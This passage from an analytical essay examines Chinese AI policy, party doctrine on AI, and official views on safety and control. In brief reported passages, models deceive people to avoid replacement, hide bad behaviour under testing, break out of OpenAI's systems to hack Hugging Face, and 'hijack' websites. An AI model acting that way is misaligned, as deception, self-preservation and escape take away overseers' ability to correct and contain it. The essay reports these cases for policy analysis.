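Over the same period the party developed what it called social management. After the protests of 1989, leaders wanted order but no longer wanted to run every detail of daily life. The state left more tasks to companies, associations and neighbourhood bodies, and used computers to keep watch. Knight traces this approach to Qian and Song, who had begun applying military systems theory to civilian affairs in the 1980s. From 2004 cities began dividing neighbourhoods into grids, each with a manager who reports problems to the city through a mapped database. Officials used the grids to trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. In Xinjiang, from 2017, the authorities used facial recognition and phone tracking to pick out Uyghurs for detention.

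Xi has described his programme in Qian's language. In 2013 he said that "comprehensively deepening reform is a complex systems engineering problem" (quoted in Hvistendahl 2018, *A revered rocket scientist set in motion China's mass surveillance*). Chinese officials also use "systems engineering" loosely, for any big job with many parts, so the remark is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing uses mathematical models to govern the country.

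One team of such engineers worked on the Three Gorges Dam and divided the problem into 14 subsystems, including geology, ecology and migration. It calculated how different water levels would affect, for example, earthquakes and the number of people who would have to move. It recommended 175 metres, and the dam's operator followed that advice. But leaders had already decided to build the dam, so the team studied only how to do it, and it spent little time consulting the 1.3 million people the project displaced.

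### Social credit without a single score

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a social credit system, which government documents call a "social systems engineering project". Hvistendahl described it in 2018 as a nationwide tracking system, due by 2020, that might bar people with poor marks from travel and social services.

Officials built the social credit system as a collection of lists and files that different agencies run for different purposes, with no national score for citizens. Courts keep a blacklist of people and companies that have ignored judgments against them, usually over debts, and people on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Regulators keep records on companies in areas such as taxes and product safety. Dozens of cities ran their own pilots, and a few gave residents points. In Rongcheng, in Shandong province, everyone started with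 1,000. Foreign reports often confused the state's system with Sesame Credit, a private company's product.

A national platform shares some of these records, but a low score in Rongcheng has no effect in Shanghai. Knight attributes part of the system's shape to tensions between central and local government. The 15th Five-Year Plan covers social credit in its chapter on the national market, alongside property rights and bankruptcy, and includes a commitment to improve how businesses and people can restore lost credit. This makes social credit look more like business regulation than Qian's map of society, although the court blacklist is a real punishment for those on it.

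### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Chinese leaders became more ambitious about AI in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. They encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). In August the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. Its targets are a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation.

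The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, as the economist Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan has little in common with Gosplan's balance sheets. Its drafters give the market the "decisive role in resource allocation", and Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, describes recent five-year plans as high-level guidance.

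The guidance reaches firms largely through prices. China's finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when government buyers compare bids. If a Chinese supplier bid 110 million yuan for a computer system and a foreign one bid 100 million, the buyer would count the Chinese bid as 88 million and choose it. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, reports that the AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector contracts had come to require it in practice.

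This avoids some of the Soviet planners' problems, because officials in Beijing don't need to know how much Zhipu could really produce. But the state still has to choose what to favour. Sun asks whether the technical bets behind the subsidies are sound, and what happens if they are not.

### Three measures of adoption

Official figures for AI adoption in 2026 differ widely. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, puts AI penetration in key industries above 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who gave a much lower figure for manufacturers. The China Internet Network Information Center counted more than 700 million generative AI users at the end of June, according to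 Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

| What officials counted | Figure | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's penetration of key industries | Over 80% | Planning agency |
| Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI | Over 30% | Industry ministry |
| People who use generative AI | Over 50% | Internet information centre |

The first two figures could both be right. If an industry counts as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, the rate for industries will be much higher than the rate for firms. None of the three figures measures progress toward the State Council's target, which concerns devices and agents. They also show little about how extensively each adopter uses AI, since a steelworks that runs its furnaces with AI and one that only has a chatbot in its sales office might both count as adopters.

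### Chatbots, courts and tenders

Local governments adopted DeepSeek within weeks. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed it by early March 2025. Guiyang, a provincial capital, used it for a chatbot, a complaints hotline and emergency dispatch. Beijing introduced an "AI civil servant" that helps people register companies and fill in forms.

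Shenzhen Government Online reports that AI cut document review time by 90 percent, with 95 percent accuracy in formatting, and that the accuracy of handling public requests rose from 70 to 95 percent. If the city's own figures are right, the improvement in handling requests matters more, because a complaint is of little use if it goes to the wrong department, while a correctly formatted report can still be false. Soviet factories also found paperwork easiest to computerise.

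Officials have left decisions to humans, at least on paper. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases for them. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning agency applied the same idea to the rest of government. Their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list 13 uses, from drafting documents to predicting market risks, and give the models a "supportive" role in all of them.

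The city of Hefei has gone further in using AI to check public contracts, where corruption is common. Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026) describes a model that took 15 minutes to evaluate a bid to supply lifts, which would normally have taken five experts three and a half hours. Since the start of 2025, the system has checked about 36,000 tender documents and flagged 3,264 suspicious clauses, including hidden terms that shut out some bidders.

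It also looks for bidders who secretly cooperate. In a sewer project, two supposedly independent bids shared 456 passages, 101 images and 44 typing errors. Local officials say such alerts have helped them solve 324 cases of collusion. Human experts later reviewed 657 of the projects the system had monitored and unanimously accepted its findings in 91 percent of them.

The method works because bidders who cheated left evidence by accident. It may work less well once bidders know about it, since they can ask another AI model to rewrite the second bid and add new typing errors.

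### Idle data centres

The rush to adopt AI also produced much waste, which Chinese economists and officials have openly complained about. Thome reports that companies and local governments announced over 500 data centres in the two years after 2022. The builders included an MSG maker and a textile manufacturer, and many of the finished centres stood unused.

In a column, the economist Sheng Songcheng (2026) criticises local AI plans for "heavy investment, light consumption". He cites an estimate that China's AI computing centres use only 30 percent of their capacity on average. One centre in a western city had filled less than half its racks and cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. Sheng thinks local governments hoped AI would replace property development as a source of growth. But a housing boom employs millions and raises sales of furniture and cars, while a centre with a thousand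 AI chips needs a few dozen staff.

Targets made this worse. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, writes that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national digital targets, often without checking demand or whether the grid could supply them. Directors of Soviet computing centres faced a similar incentive, because their superiors judged them by the hours their machines ran. Some of the empty centres in China may fill up as demand grows, though Sheng warns that AI equipment loses most of its value within a few years.

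The central government wants to pool the country's computing power and send work to centres with spare capacity. This is close to the problems Kantorovich solved, because planners can state the goal and can meter how busy a machine is without relying on its owner's report. But Sheng finds that the arrangements for scheduling, metering and trading computing power between regions are still immature. He also describes a surplus of inefficient computing power alongside a shortage of the useful kind, which better scheduling cannot fix.

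In October 2026 Beijing warned against reckless technology investment, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). The guidelines for government models had already told officials to avoid building redundant systems, forcing the use of AI and repeatedly requesting the same data. The guidelines call such habits "digital formalism", meaning digital work that officials do mainly for show.

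Local showpiece projects still continue. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) praises an AI agent that developers built with a single Shanghai subdistrict and previewed at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. This does not necessarily break the rules, because an agent can run on a model that somebody else operates, but it suggests that local officials can still win favourable publicity with their own AI tools.

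### Who gets to read the records

Under the guidelines, provinces and central departments may run models and offer them to the offices below them. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and smaller units should in principle use their superiors' models instead of building their own. This saves money, since installing a model like DeepSeek can cost millions of yuan (China Daily, 2025), and it also changes which offices can see which information.

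For example, a county that wants AI to sort residents' complaints sends them through the province's model, on a platform that the province runs and monitors. Previously, county leaders might have written the only summary their superiors saw. Now the province could count the complaints itself and ask the county to explain why it reported ten burst pipes when residents had reported ninety.

The province gains most from this arrangement. County leaders can less easily make bad news look better, but they also don't have to pay to run a model. Technology companies gain customers, and the guidelines suggest paying them according to use. This gives companies a reason to encourage pointless queries, which the office paying the bill has a reason to resist. It is less certain that Beijing benefits, because a provincial leader who can see the counties' true figures may still report better-looking ones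 to Beijing. The central government would therefore need its own access to the records.

Officials have objected when software was used to examine their conduct. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, an anti-corruption system that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with party disciplinary bodies. It searched more than 150 government databases for signs such as an unusual rise in an official's savings or a public contract in a relative's name. The newspaper said the system had caught about 8,700 officials since 2012, although only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, had tried it and several of those had since switched it off.

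Zero Trust is older than today's language models, and the decision to stop using it may also have had legal or technical reasons. But Hefei's system has a safer target, because it mostly exposes companies and the junior staff who write tenders, while Zero Trust could expose the people who decided whether to keep it.

### Can AI tell leaders the truth?

Autocrats have trouble learning what is going on, because people who bring bad news or criticise the government may suffer for it. Political scientists disagree about whether AI eases this problem or makes it worse.

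Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI worsens decision-making in authoritarian states such as China. A model learns from data that the government's own policies and prejudices have shaped. Its advice then guides new policies, which produce more data of the same kind. Democracies have biased models too, but elections and a free press give them more chances to notice the bias.

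Suppose two districts each have 100 disturbances a year. Out of old prejudice, the police send 60 officers to the first and 40 to the second, and each officer records one disturbance. A model that assigns officers in proportion to recorded disturbances will send 60 and 40 again next year. Its forecasts will match the new records exactly, so nobody will find out that the districts have the same number of disturbances.

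*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, presents evidence that AI helps autocrats limit protest. They compared over 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports, with records of almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. After unrest in an area, its police bought more facial recognition technology. To test whether the technology itself reduced protest, they used changes in the weather, which make people more or less likely to protest. Where police had already bought more of the technology, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts later wrote more software, including for private customers.

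The evidence is good but has limits. Because of censorship, news reports miss many protests. The data also end before language models were widely adopted and before November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite surveillance cameras and phone tracking apps.

The two arguments are compatible, because cameras can help the police prevent a protest without showing leaders why people wanted to hold one. Leaders can also learn from protests. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of the 2022 demonstrations, although it is unclear how much the demonstrations contributed to that decision. If surveillance had prevented the demonstrations, leaders would have had one less sign of how unpopular the restrictions were.

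The newer language models could help with a different part of the problem by reading millions of complaints that no official has time for. The guidelines propose using AI to judge policies from public feedback, market reactions and levels of satisfaction. But they also tell departments to have training data for government models reviewed and approved, drawing on the news media's experience in checking content. A model trained this way may be better at recognising approved opinions than at noticing unexpected ones.

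How much leaders learn will depend on what people are willing to tell them. A resident who calls Guiyang's hotline about a burst pipe has good reason to report it accurately because she wants it repaired, as did the Chilean managers who telexed for fuel during the truckers' strike. She has much less reason to tell the hotline that a national policy is a mistake.

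## AI as a promise in Chinese party doctrine

Officials in Guiyang and Hefei use AI for work their offices already did, but Marxist theory gives the party reason to expect much more from it. Marx taught that a society's productive forces, meaning its tools, skills and knowledge, grow until they no longer fit the way the society arranges ownership and pay. Communism, in which people receive what they need whether or not they have earned it, requires great abundance. A machine that does most of the work fits easily into this theory. Cybernetics was harder to fit in because it was itself a theory of how societies work.

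### Who promises what

Marx counted science among the productive forces, and Deng Xiaoping built much of his reform programme on that idea. Bequelin credits China's later rise to Deng's view of technology as a productive force in its own right. In September 2023 Xi Jinping updated the idea with "new quality productive forces", meaning growth that comes more from advanced technology than from extra workers and capital. In *On New Quality Productive Forces in the Age of AI* (2025), Zhang Jinming presents the phrase as an advance in Marxist theory and expects these forces to help dissolve capitalism.

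Party leaders promise less. According to the commentator Zhao Minglan, Xi told ministers and provincial officials in early 2026 that AI was a change on the scale of steam, electricity and the internet. That July, as quoted in *Let AI, This Fine Horse, Run Fast and Steadily* (People's Daily, 2026), he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and said AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

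Articles in the party press are similarly restrained, presenting AI as a source of growth, national strength and shared benefits rather than as a path to communism. *Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI Development* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), published in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, treats AI as a driver of industrial change and a strategic question for China. In a People's Daily commentary, Huan Yu Ping (2026) hopes that international cooperation will spread the benefits to "the people of all countries".

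The bolder claims come from academics, whose articles do not commit the party to anything. Wang Ke (2021), then a doctoral student, argues in *The Role of AI in Realising the "Two Inevitables"* that AI can help bring about the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat, as the *Communist Manifesto* predicted. The Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai (2018), in *AI Has Arrived, Can Communism Be Far Behind?*, tells readers they can take his essay as science fiction. Liu Haijun (2021) is more conventional in *The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradox of Its Development*. Liu thinks AI will turn workers into a "useless class" under private ownership, and that only public ownership can turn the time AI saves into free time for everyone.

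Some party theorists dislike the idea that technology will bring communism by itself. In *The Western Left's Digital Reconstruction of Communism*, Gong Yongdan warns against foreign left-wing writers who expect a technological "singularity" to bring it about, and insists on the leadership of the party. Gong has a political as well as a philosophical reason to object, because if machines could deliver communism unaided, nobody would need a party to lead the way.

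### From robots to a basic income

Chen Mingsheng's *AI Development, Changes in the Mode of Production and Common Prosperity* (2024) gives a much fuller account of how AI might prepare the way. Chen is a business school professor in Beijing, and the article appeared in the academic journal *Studies on Marxism*. He starts from the official dictionary of occupations. He thinks AI can replace the repetitive work that farm, factory, office, transport and bank workers mostly do, but not the creative or "spiritual" work of managers, researchers, teachers and carers. Most Chinese jobs are in the repetitive group.

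This causes trouble for a system that pays people according to their labour. Take an invented coat factory before and after automation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 10 |
| Hours worked per day | 800 | 80 |
| Coats per day | 400 | 800 |
| Labour per coat | 2 hours | 6 minutes |

Under the labour theory of value, the workers now add only a tenth as much value, even though the factory makes twice as many coats. Orthodox writers accept this. Cheng Meng (2026), in *On the Commodification of Labor Power*, argues that knowledge plays a bigger part in production than before but labour is still the only source of value. This keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't help the ninety people who have lost their wages and still need coats.

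Chen proposes changing what counts as a contribution. He argues that science and cooperation account for most of the output in an automated factory. Marx called these "natural forces" of social labour because capitalists get them for nothing. In Chen's view, the whole people created them over generations, through learning, invention and working together, so the whole people should share what they produce. He therefore supports a basic income, paid to every individual regardless of need or work.

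Taxes on profits and robots would pay for some of this, but Chen relies mainly on the profits of state firms. He expects AI to strengthen these firms because they have plenty of capital and can wait for returns. Automation would also leave them with fewer employees to manage. He thinks the state could take their profits without discouraging investment, since the people own the firms.

The Soviet record makes this last step doubtful. Replacing Soviet workers with robots would not have stopped directors from hiding spare capacity. A Chinese manager who knows the state will take any extra profit has a similar reason to report less of it or spend it inside the firm.

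Chen's list of safe jobs also looks less plausible than it did in 2024. He says AI cannot produce new knowledge, but AI has since found the linear programming algorithm that OpenAI released in November 2026. If AI can take over creative work too, more people will need the basic income and have no wages to add to it.

Marx and Engels imagined a communist citizen hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon and writing criticism after dinner, and readers have long wondered who would keep the factories running. Chen answers that machines would take over the strict discipline of industrial work, leaving people free to choose what they do. Wang Tian'en (2024), in *An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labor Theory in Information Technology*, similarly thinks that once AI does the repetitive work, people could come to want creative work for its own sake.

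### Planning with big data

In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that planning would play a growing part in the economy over the next thirty years. He said data would work like an X-ray machine for the economy, so that "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". Mises Wire's *Will "Big Data" Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes the speech and gives the Austrian school's reply that records of past purchases cannot show what people will want next, and that a state that owns everything has no market prices to calculate with.

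The point about past purchases is fairly weak, since private retailers also forecast from old sales, often well. The point about prices is Mises's 1920 argument, which Kantorovich had partly answered.

Some Chinese scholars took up Ma's idea. *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan, 2017) returned to Oskar Lange's 1930s model and outlined a "plan-oriented market economy". In 2018 Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued in the *Washington Post* that AI in private hands would concentrate wealth, so society should own it, and that it might finally make a planned economy work.

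Feng's two claims don't depend on each other. A state could own its AI companies and distribute their profits while letting prices guide production, much as Chen proposes. A government could also try to plan with data it bought from private firms.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Industrial Revolution and Institutions* (2018), the economist Xu Chenggang rejected the new planning on several grounds. His best argument is that big data comes from markets. Alibaba can learn how much people will pay for a coat because sellers compete and customers can go elsewhere. If planners set the prices and choose the coats, the records will mostly show what planners offered. People would also have less reason to invent.

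Xu adds that some knowledge is "soft", meaning nobody can measure it or pass it on, so the data will always be incomplete. This is close to Hayek's point about the foreman and his machine. Xu also argues that people reason imperfectly, so a machine that imitates them cannot plan better than they do. This argument is less convincing, because the draughts programs Wiener described could already beat the people who wrote them.

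In *Market-Type Planned Economy*, He Da'an (2023) defends a version of Ma's idea. In his scheme, firms would have complete information, and advanced technology would guide the use of resources in place of arbitrary decisions by officials. He says this has theoretical value but will have no practical relevance for a long time.

The government has never adopted data-driven planning as a replacement for the market, and the current five-year plan keeps the market's decisive role. In a lecture to the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the economist Huang Yiping called the digital economy "an important achievement of market-oriented reforms" (translated by the newsletter Bilby). Officials want more data, as their grids and platforms show, but they use it mostly to supervise and subsidise firms that set their own prices.

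### Can a machine think?

Marxist philosophers have a ready answer to the idea of a thinking machine. Wang Weiguang, a senior philosopher on the standing committee of China's national political advisory body, published a version of it in 2026, translated by David Cowhig (2026) in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*. Wang argues that human thought grows out of social practice, in which people work together, inherit a culture and become aware of themselves, and that a machine does none of this. He grants that AI can greatly surpass human thought in many activities but doubts that it can ever completely replace human thought. He concludes that humanity, having created AI, "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

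That conclusion does not follow from the rest. A system can pursue a goal its owners did not intend without having culture or self-awareness, and people have often made things they could not control.

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much less confident. He discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), which the newspaper published on 9 January 2026. Zeng describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool that approaches or matches human intelligence, but superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness and ideas that people would struggle to understand. He warns that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its greater abilities could turn the difference into a catastrophe.

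Zeng cites experiments in which existing models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. Developers now train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and he doubts this would work on a superintelligence. He would rather it developed empathy and a moral sense of its own. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview, he says it is "better to slow down a bit" and make the technology safe.

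The interview suggested that people could discuss the subject in the party's main newspaper, though Zeng spoke as a scientist and did not announce policy. He and Wang disagree about the danger, but both connect it with consciousness. A government that did the same might wait for signs of consciousness when it should be checking what a system can do.

Other scholars question whether AI will remain a tool. Yang Qingfeng (2025) argues in *Reflections on AI Continuity Theory* that superintelligence would be a new kind of agent, not the next in a series of better tools. Yang notes in *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations* that economic relations remain relations between people if AI is a tool, but change if it is an agent. That change would be hard to reconcile with a theory of history based on conflict between human classes. Xiang Jiuyu (2026) supports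 close cooperation with machines in *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization*, but fears a "reversal of sovereignty" in which machines come to dominate the people who depend on them.

### What the laboratories expect

Jacques Thibodeau's tentative impression in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously as a goal but don't expect artificial superintelligence (ASI).

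In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the CEO defines AGI as average human performance across a wide range of tasks and calls it a matter of time. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the current five-year plan's call to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Many of the researchers she discusses expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, a slower route than software that rewrites itself. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should concentrate on using AI to solve practical problems.

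But other laboratory leaders have gone further. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. According to Qian, Wu argues that AI can get past the limits of human data by learning from the physical world and then improving its own training and design. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

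By November 2026, according to Thibodeau, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Anyone who expects this to work should also expect AI to surpass the average person, unless they have a reason to think progress will stop there. ShanghaiTech's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists factors that might slow progress, such as shortages of data and energy, and describes gradual change as more likely than a sudden explosion. These are reasons to expect superintelligence later rather than to doubt that it will come.

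The laboratories' work is probably better evidence than the words they use. Qian reports that a state-backed institute in Shanghai built a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating research and programming is useful whatever people believe about AGI.

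Official use of the word "superintelligence" has also become harder to interpret. In September 2026, Donald Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry then said it respected the change (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao replied that a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity much outside the technology sector (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

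Thibodeau's description fits the government's published plans better than it fits the laboratories, and it does not fit all of China's academics. In July 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues published *Risk Shifts and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Fudan University report.

### A workers' party without workers

The Soviet Programme of 1961 promised communism to people then living, so they could see when it failed to arrive. Chinese leaders have avoided setting such a date. Their AI targets are for the spread of devices and agents, which officials can count generously. "Common prosperity", the party's slogan for sharing wealth more evenly, is a riskier promise because people can compare it with their own pay. If AI destroys their jobs, leaders who praised AI as a source of shared wealth will find it hard to deny responsibility.

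The loss of most work would also pose a more basic problem for the party, because China's constitution describes a state led by the working class and the party calls itself that class's vanguard. Chen's basic income would let the party keep a similar role. Citizens would have a claim on the country's output as its owners, and the party would manage the property for them.

They would be unusual owners, since they could not sell their shares, dismiss the managers or vote out the government. Workers in a party-state also have few formal rights, but they can reduce the state's output by slowing down or stopping work. People who live on a state payment have no such leverage. AI could therefore make it easier for the party to support everyone while giving it less economic reason to do so. Fear of unrest would still be a strong reason to pay, though better surveillance might weaken that too. Chen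 does not say how large the payment should be, or what people could do if the state reduced it.

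## AI as a threat to party control

The party expects AI to make China richer, but it also has reasons to fear it. People can use AI to produce content that the censors forbid. A company or a foreign government can use it to gain power that the party cannot direct. And a sufficiently capable system might stop obeying anyone, including party officials.

The party has decades of experience with forbidden content and rivals, but none with AI that escapes human control. Chinese officials use the phrase "safe and controllable" for all three concerns, so it is easy to mistake a censorship rule for a precaution against losing control of AI.

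### Rules for chatbots

Chinese censors developed their methods for online posts, which they can delete. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private, so the user reads it before a censor can delete it. The government therefore checks models before the public can use them.

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Companies must ensure that their models' output reflects "core socialist values" and does not call for the overthrow of the state or the socialist system. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also assess its security and file it with the regulator. Officials test the model, and companies generally wait for their approval before launching, so filing works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

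A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 describes how to test which questions a model refuses. Each company keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and heroes. The party wants models to spread its own views as well as withhold those of its critics, so a model that refused every political question would fail.

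The 2023 measures exempt models that a laboratory builds but does not offer to the public in China. This exemption makes sense if the worry is what people read, but not as a precaution against loss of control, since a dangerous system could escape from a laboratory that had no customers. According to a New York Times report that Cowhig reproduces, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

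### Companies and foreign rivals

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who had predicted a bigger role for planning, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance. Party leaders said they aimed to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". State-backed funds also bought 1 percent stakes, known as "golden shares", in important subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board.

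This is good evidence that the party can discipline a technology company when it wants to, though none of it was about AI models. Ma was very rich but had no ministry behind him, which made him easier to overrule than the Soviet finance minister who helped stop OGAS. The party has been friendlier since it began to need AI companies. In February 2025 Xi received Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with entrepreneurs, but the state kept its shares.

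Foreign companies are harder for China to discipline, so it has tried to depend on them less. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li describes how three leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' full weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. Companies and universities can download these models and run them on their own servers without paying for access. This weakens the American companies that charge for it. It probably also limits the power of Chinese AI companies at home, since a ministry that fell out with one of them could keep running that company's model.

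But nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. The largest of the three, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive, although running the model takes a rack of expensive chips. People who copy a model can also remove its censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese rules forbid, and released it as "R1 1776". Publishing weights therefore makes a foreign monopoly less likely, but it would also make a loss of control harder to reverse.

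### Chen Yixin's six dangers

Chen Yixin is the minister of state security, which makes him head of China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. As Caixin reports, he tied it to the current five-year plan's call to modernise national security. Chen lists six dangers, in this order:

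| | Danger | Chen's main examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" spread deepfakes, AI-written rumours and posts from automated accounts |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | New American models find software flaws and link them into attacks |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mine data, and Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI |
| 4 | Technological monopoly | Countries with a lead use export controls and closed systems to hold others back |
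| 5 | Social governance | Algorithms are opaque, people poison data, and nobody answers for automated decisions |
| 6 | War | Armies use AI to find targets, as in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran |

People cause the harm in nearly all of these. Only the fifth is partly about machines that go wrong without an enemy's involvement, and there Chen means bias, privacy and legal responsibility rather than a system that nobody can stop. He treats political rumours as a direct threat to "political security, institutional security and ideological security".

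Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, concludes that the party worries mostly about keeping political control. The order of the list is only weak evidence for that, because a minister whose job is to catch spies and subversives would probably put them near the top whatever he thought about superintelligence. Four days later, his ministry also publicised an incident in which, according to a China News Service headline, AI itself had "hijacked" websites and secretly built an "underground forum".

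Chen's remedy is to supervise AI more closely while developing it further. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, faster laws and a platform that monitors risks and gives early warning. He also wants more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI, which would help China build stronger models. This combination follows from the policy he sets out at the start, which, in Cowhig's translation, treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

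### Xi's demand for human control

Other parts of the government do talk about loss of control. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a speech that People's Daily printed the next day. He asked how people should live with machines when they "begin to think". He said AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control. Xinhua quoted him calling for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for timely measures to prevent loss of control.

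Xi did not say which humans should have control. A machine that obeyed a company's engineers and ignored the party would fit his wording, though that is hardly what he meant. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is more specific. Its third article states that cybersecurity work upholds the leadership of the party, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains. The law also now has its first clause on AI, which supports research while calling for ethical rules and for risk monitoring and assessment. The party attached much the same condition, upholding its leadership, to systems theory in the 1980s.

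On 1 September, Wang Lihong, an official of the Cyberspace Administration, gave reporters a list of five AI risks. TMTPost's *AI Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026) reports that she put unreliable technology first, leaps in capability that were creating "extreme loss-of-control risks" second, and foreign technological dominance last. Less than two weeks later, her agency's magazine published Chen's list, which omits loss of control. The lists do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the leadership had not settled on a single ranking of dangers.

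Later that month China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the researcher Gabriel Wagner highlights its sections on autonomous agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models and recursive self-improvement. The first edition, in 2024, had already covered loss of control, warning that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The third edition ties this risk more closely to existing systems. But the framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

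China may pass an AI law. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The State Council had promised a draft AI law in 2023 but dropped it from its plans in 2025, so the announcement is weaker evidence of a coming law than a bill would be.

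Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, proposed one version of a life-cycle approach in People's Daily on 1 December. He wants safety requirements at every stage from development and testing to retirement. High-risk systems would need permission to operate, records that auditors can check, and people ready to take over. Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. If the eventual law covers development as he proposes, it could close the gap that the 2023 measures left for laboratories. However, Zhang does not mention any role in drafting the law, and he is as keen as Chen to keep AI growing.

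### The *Qiushi* essay

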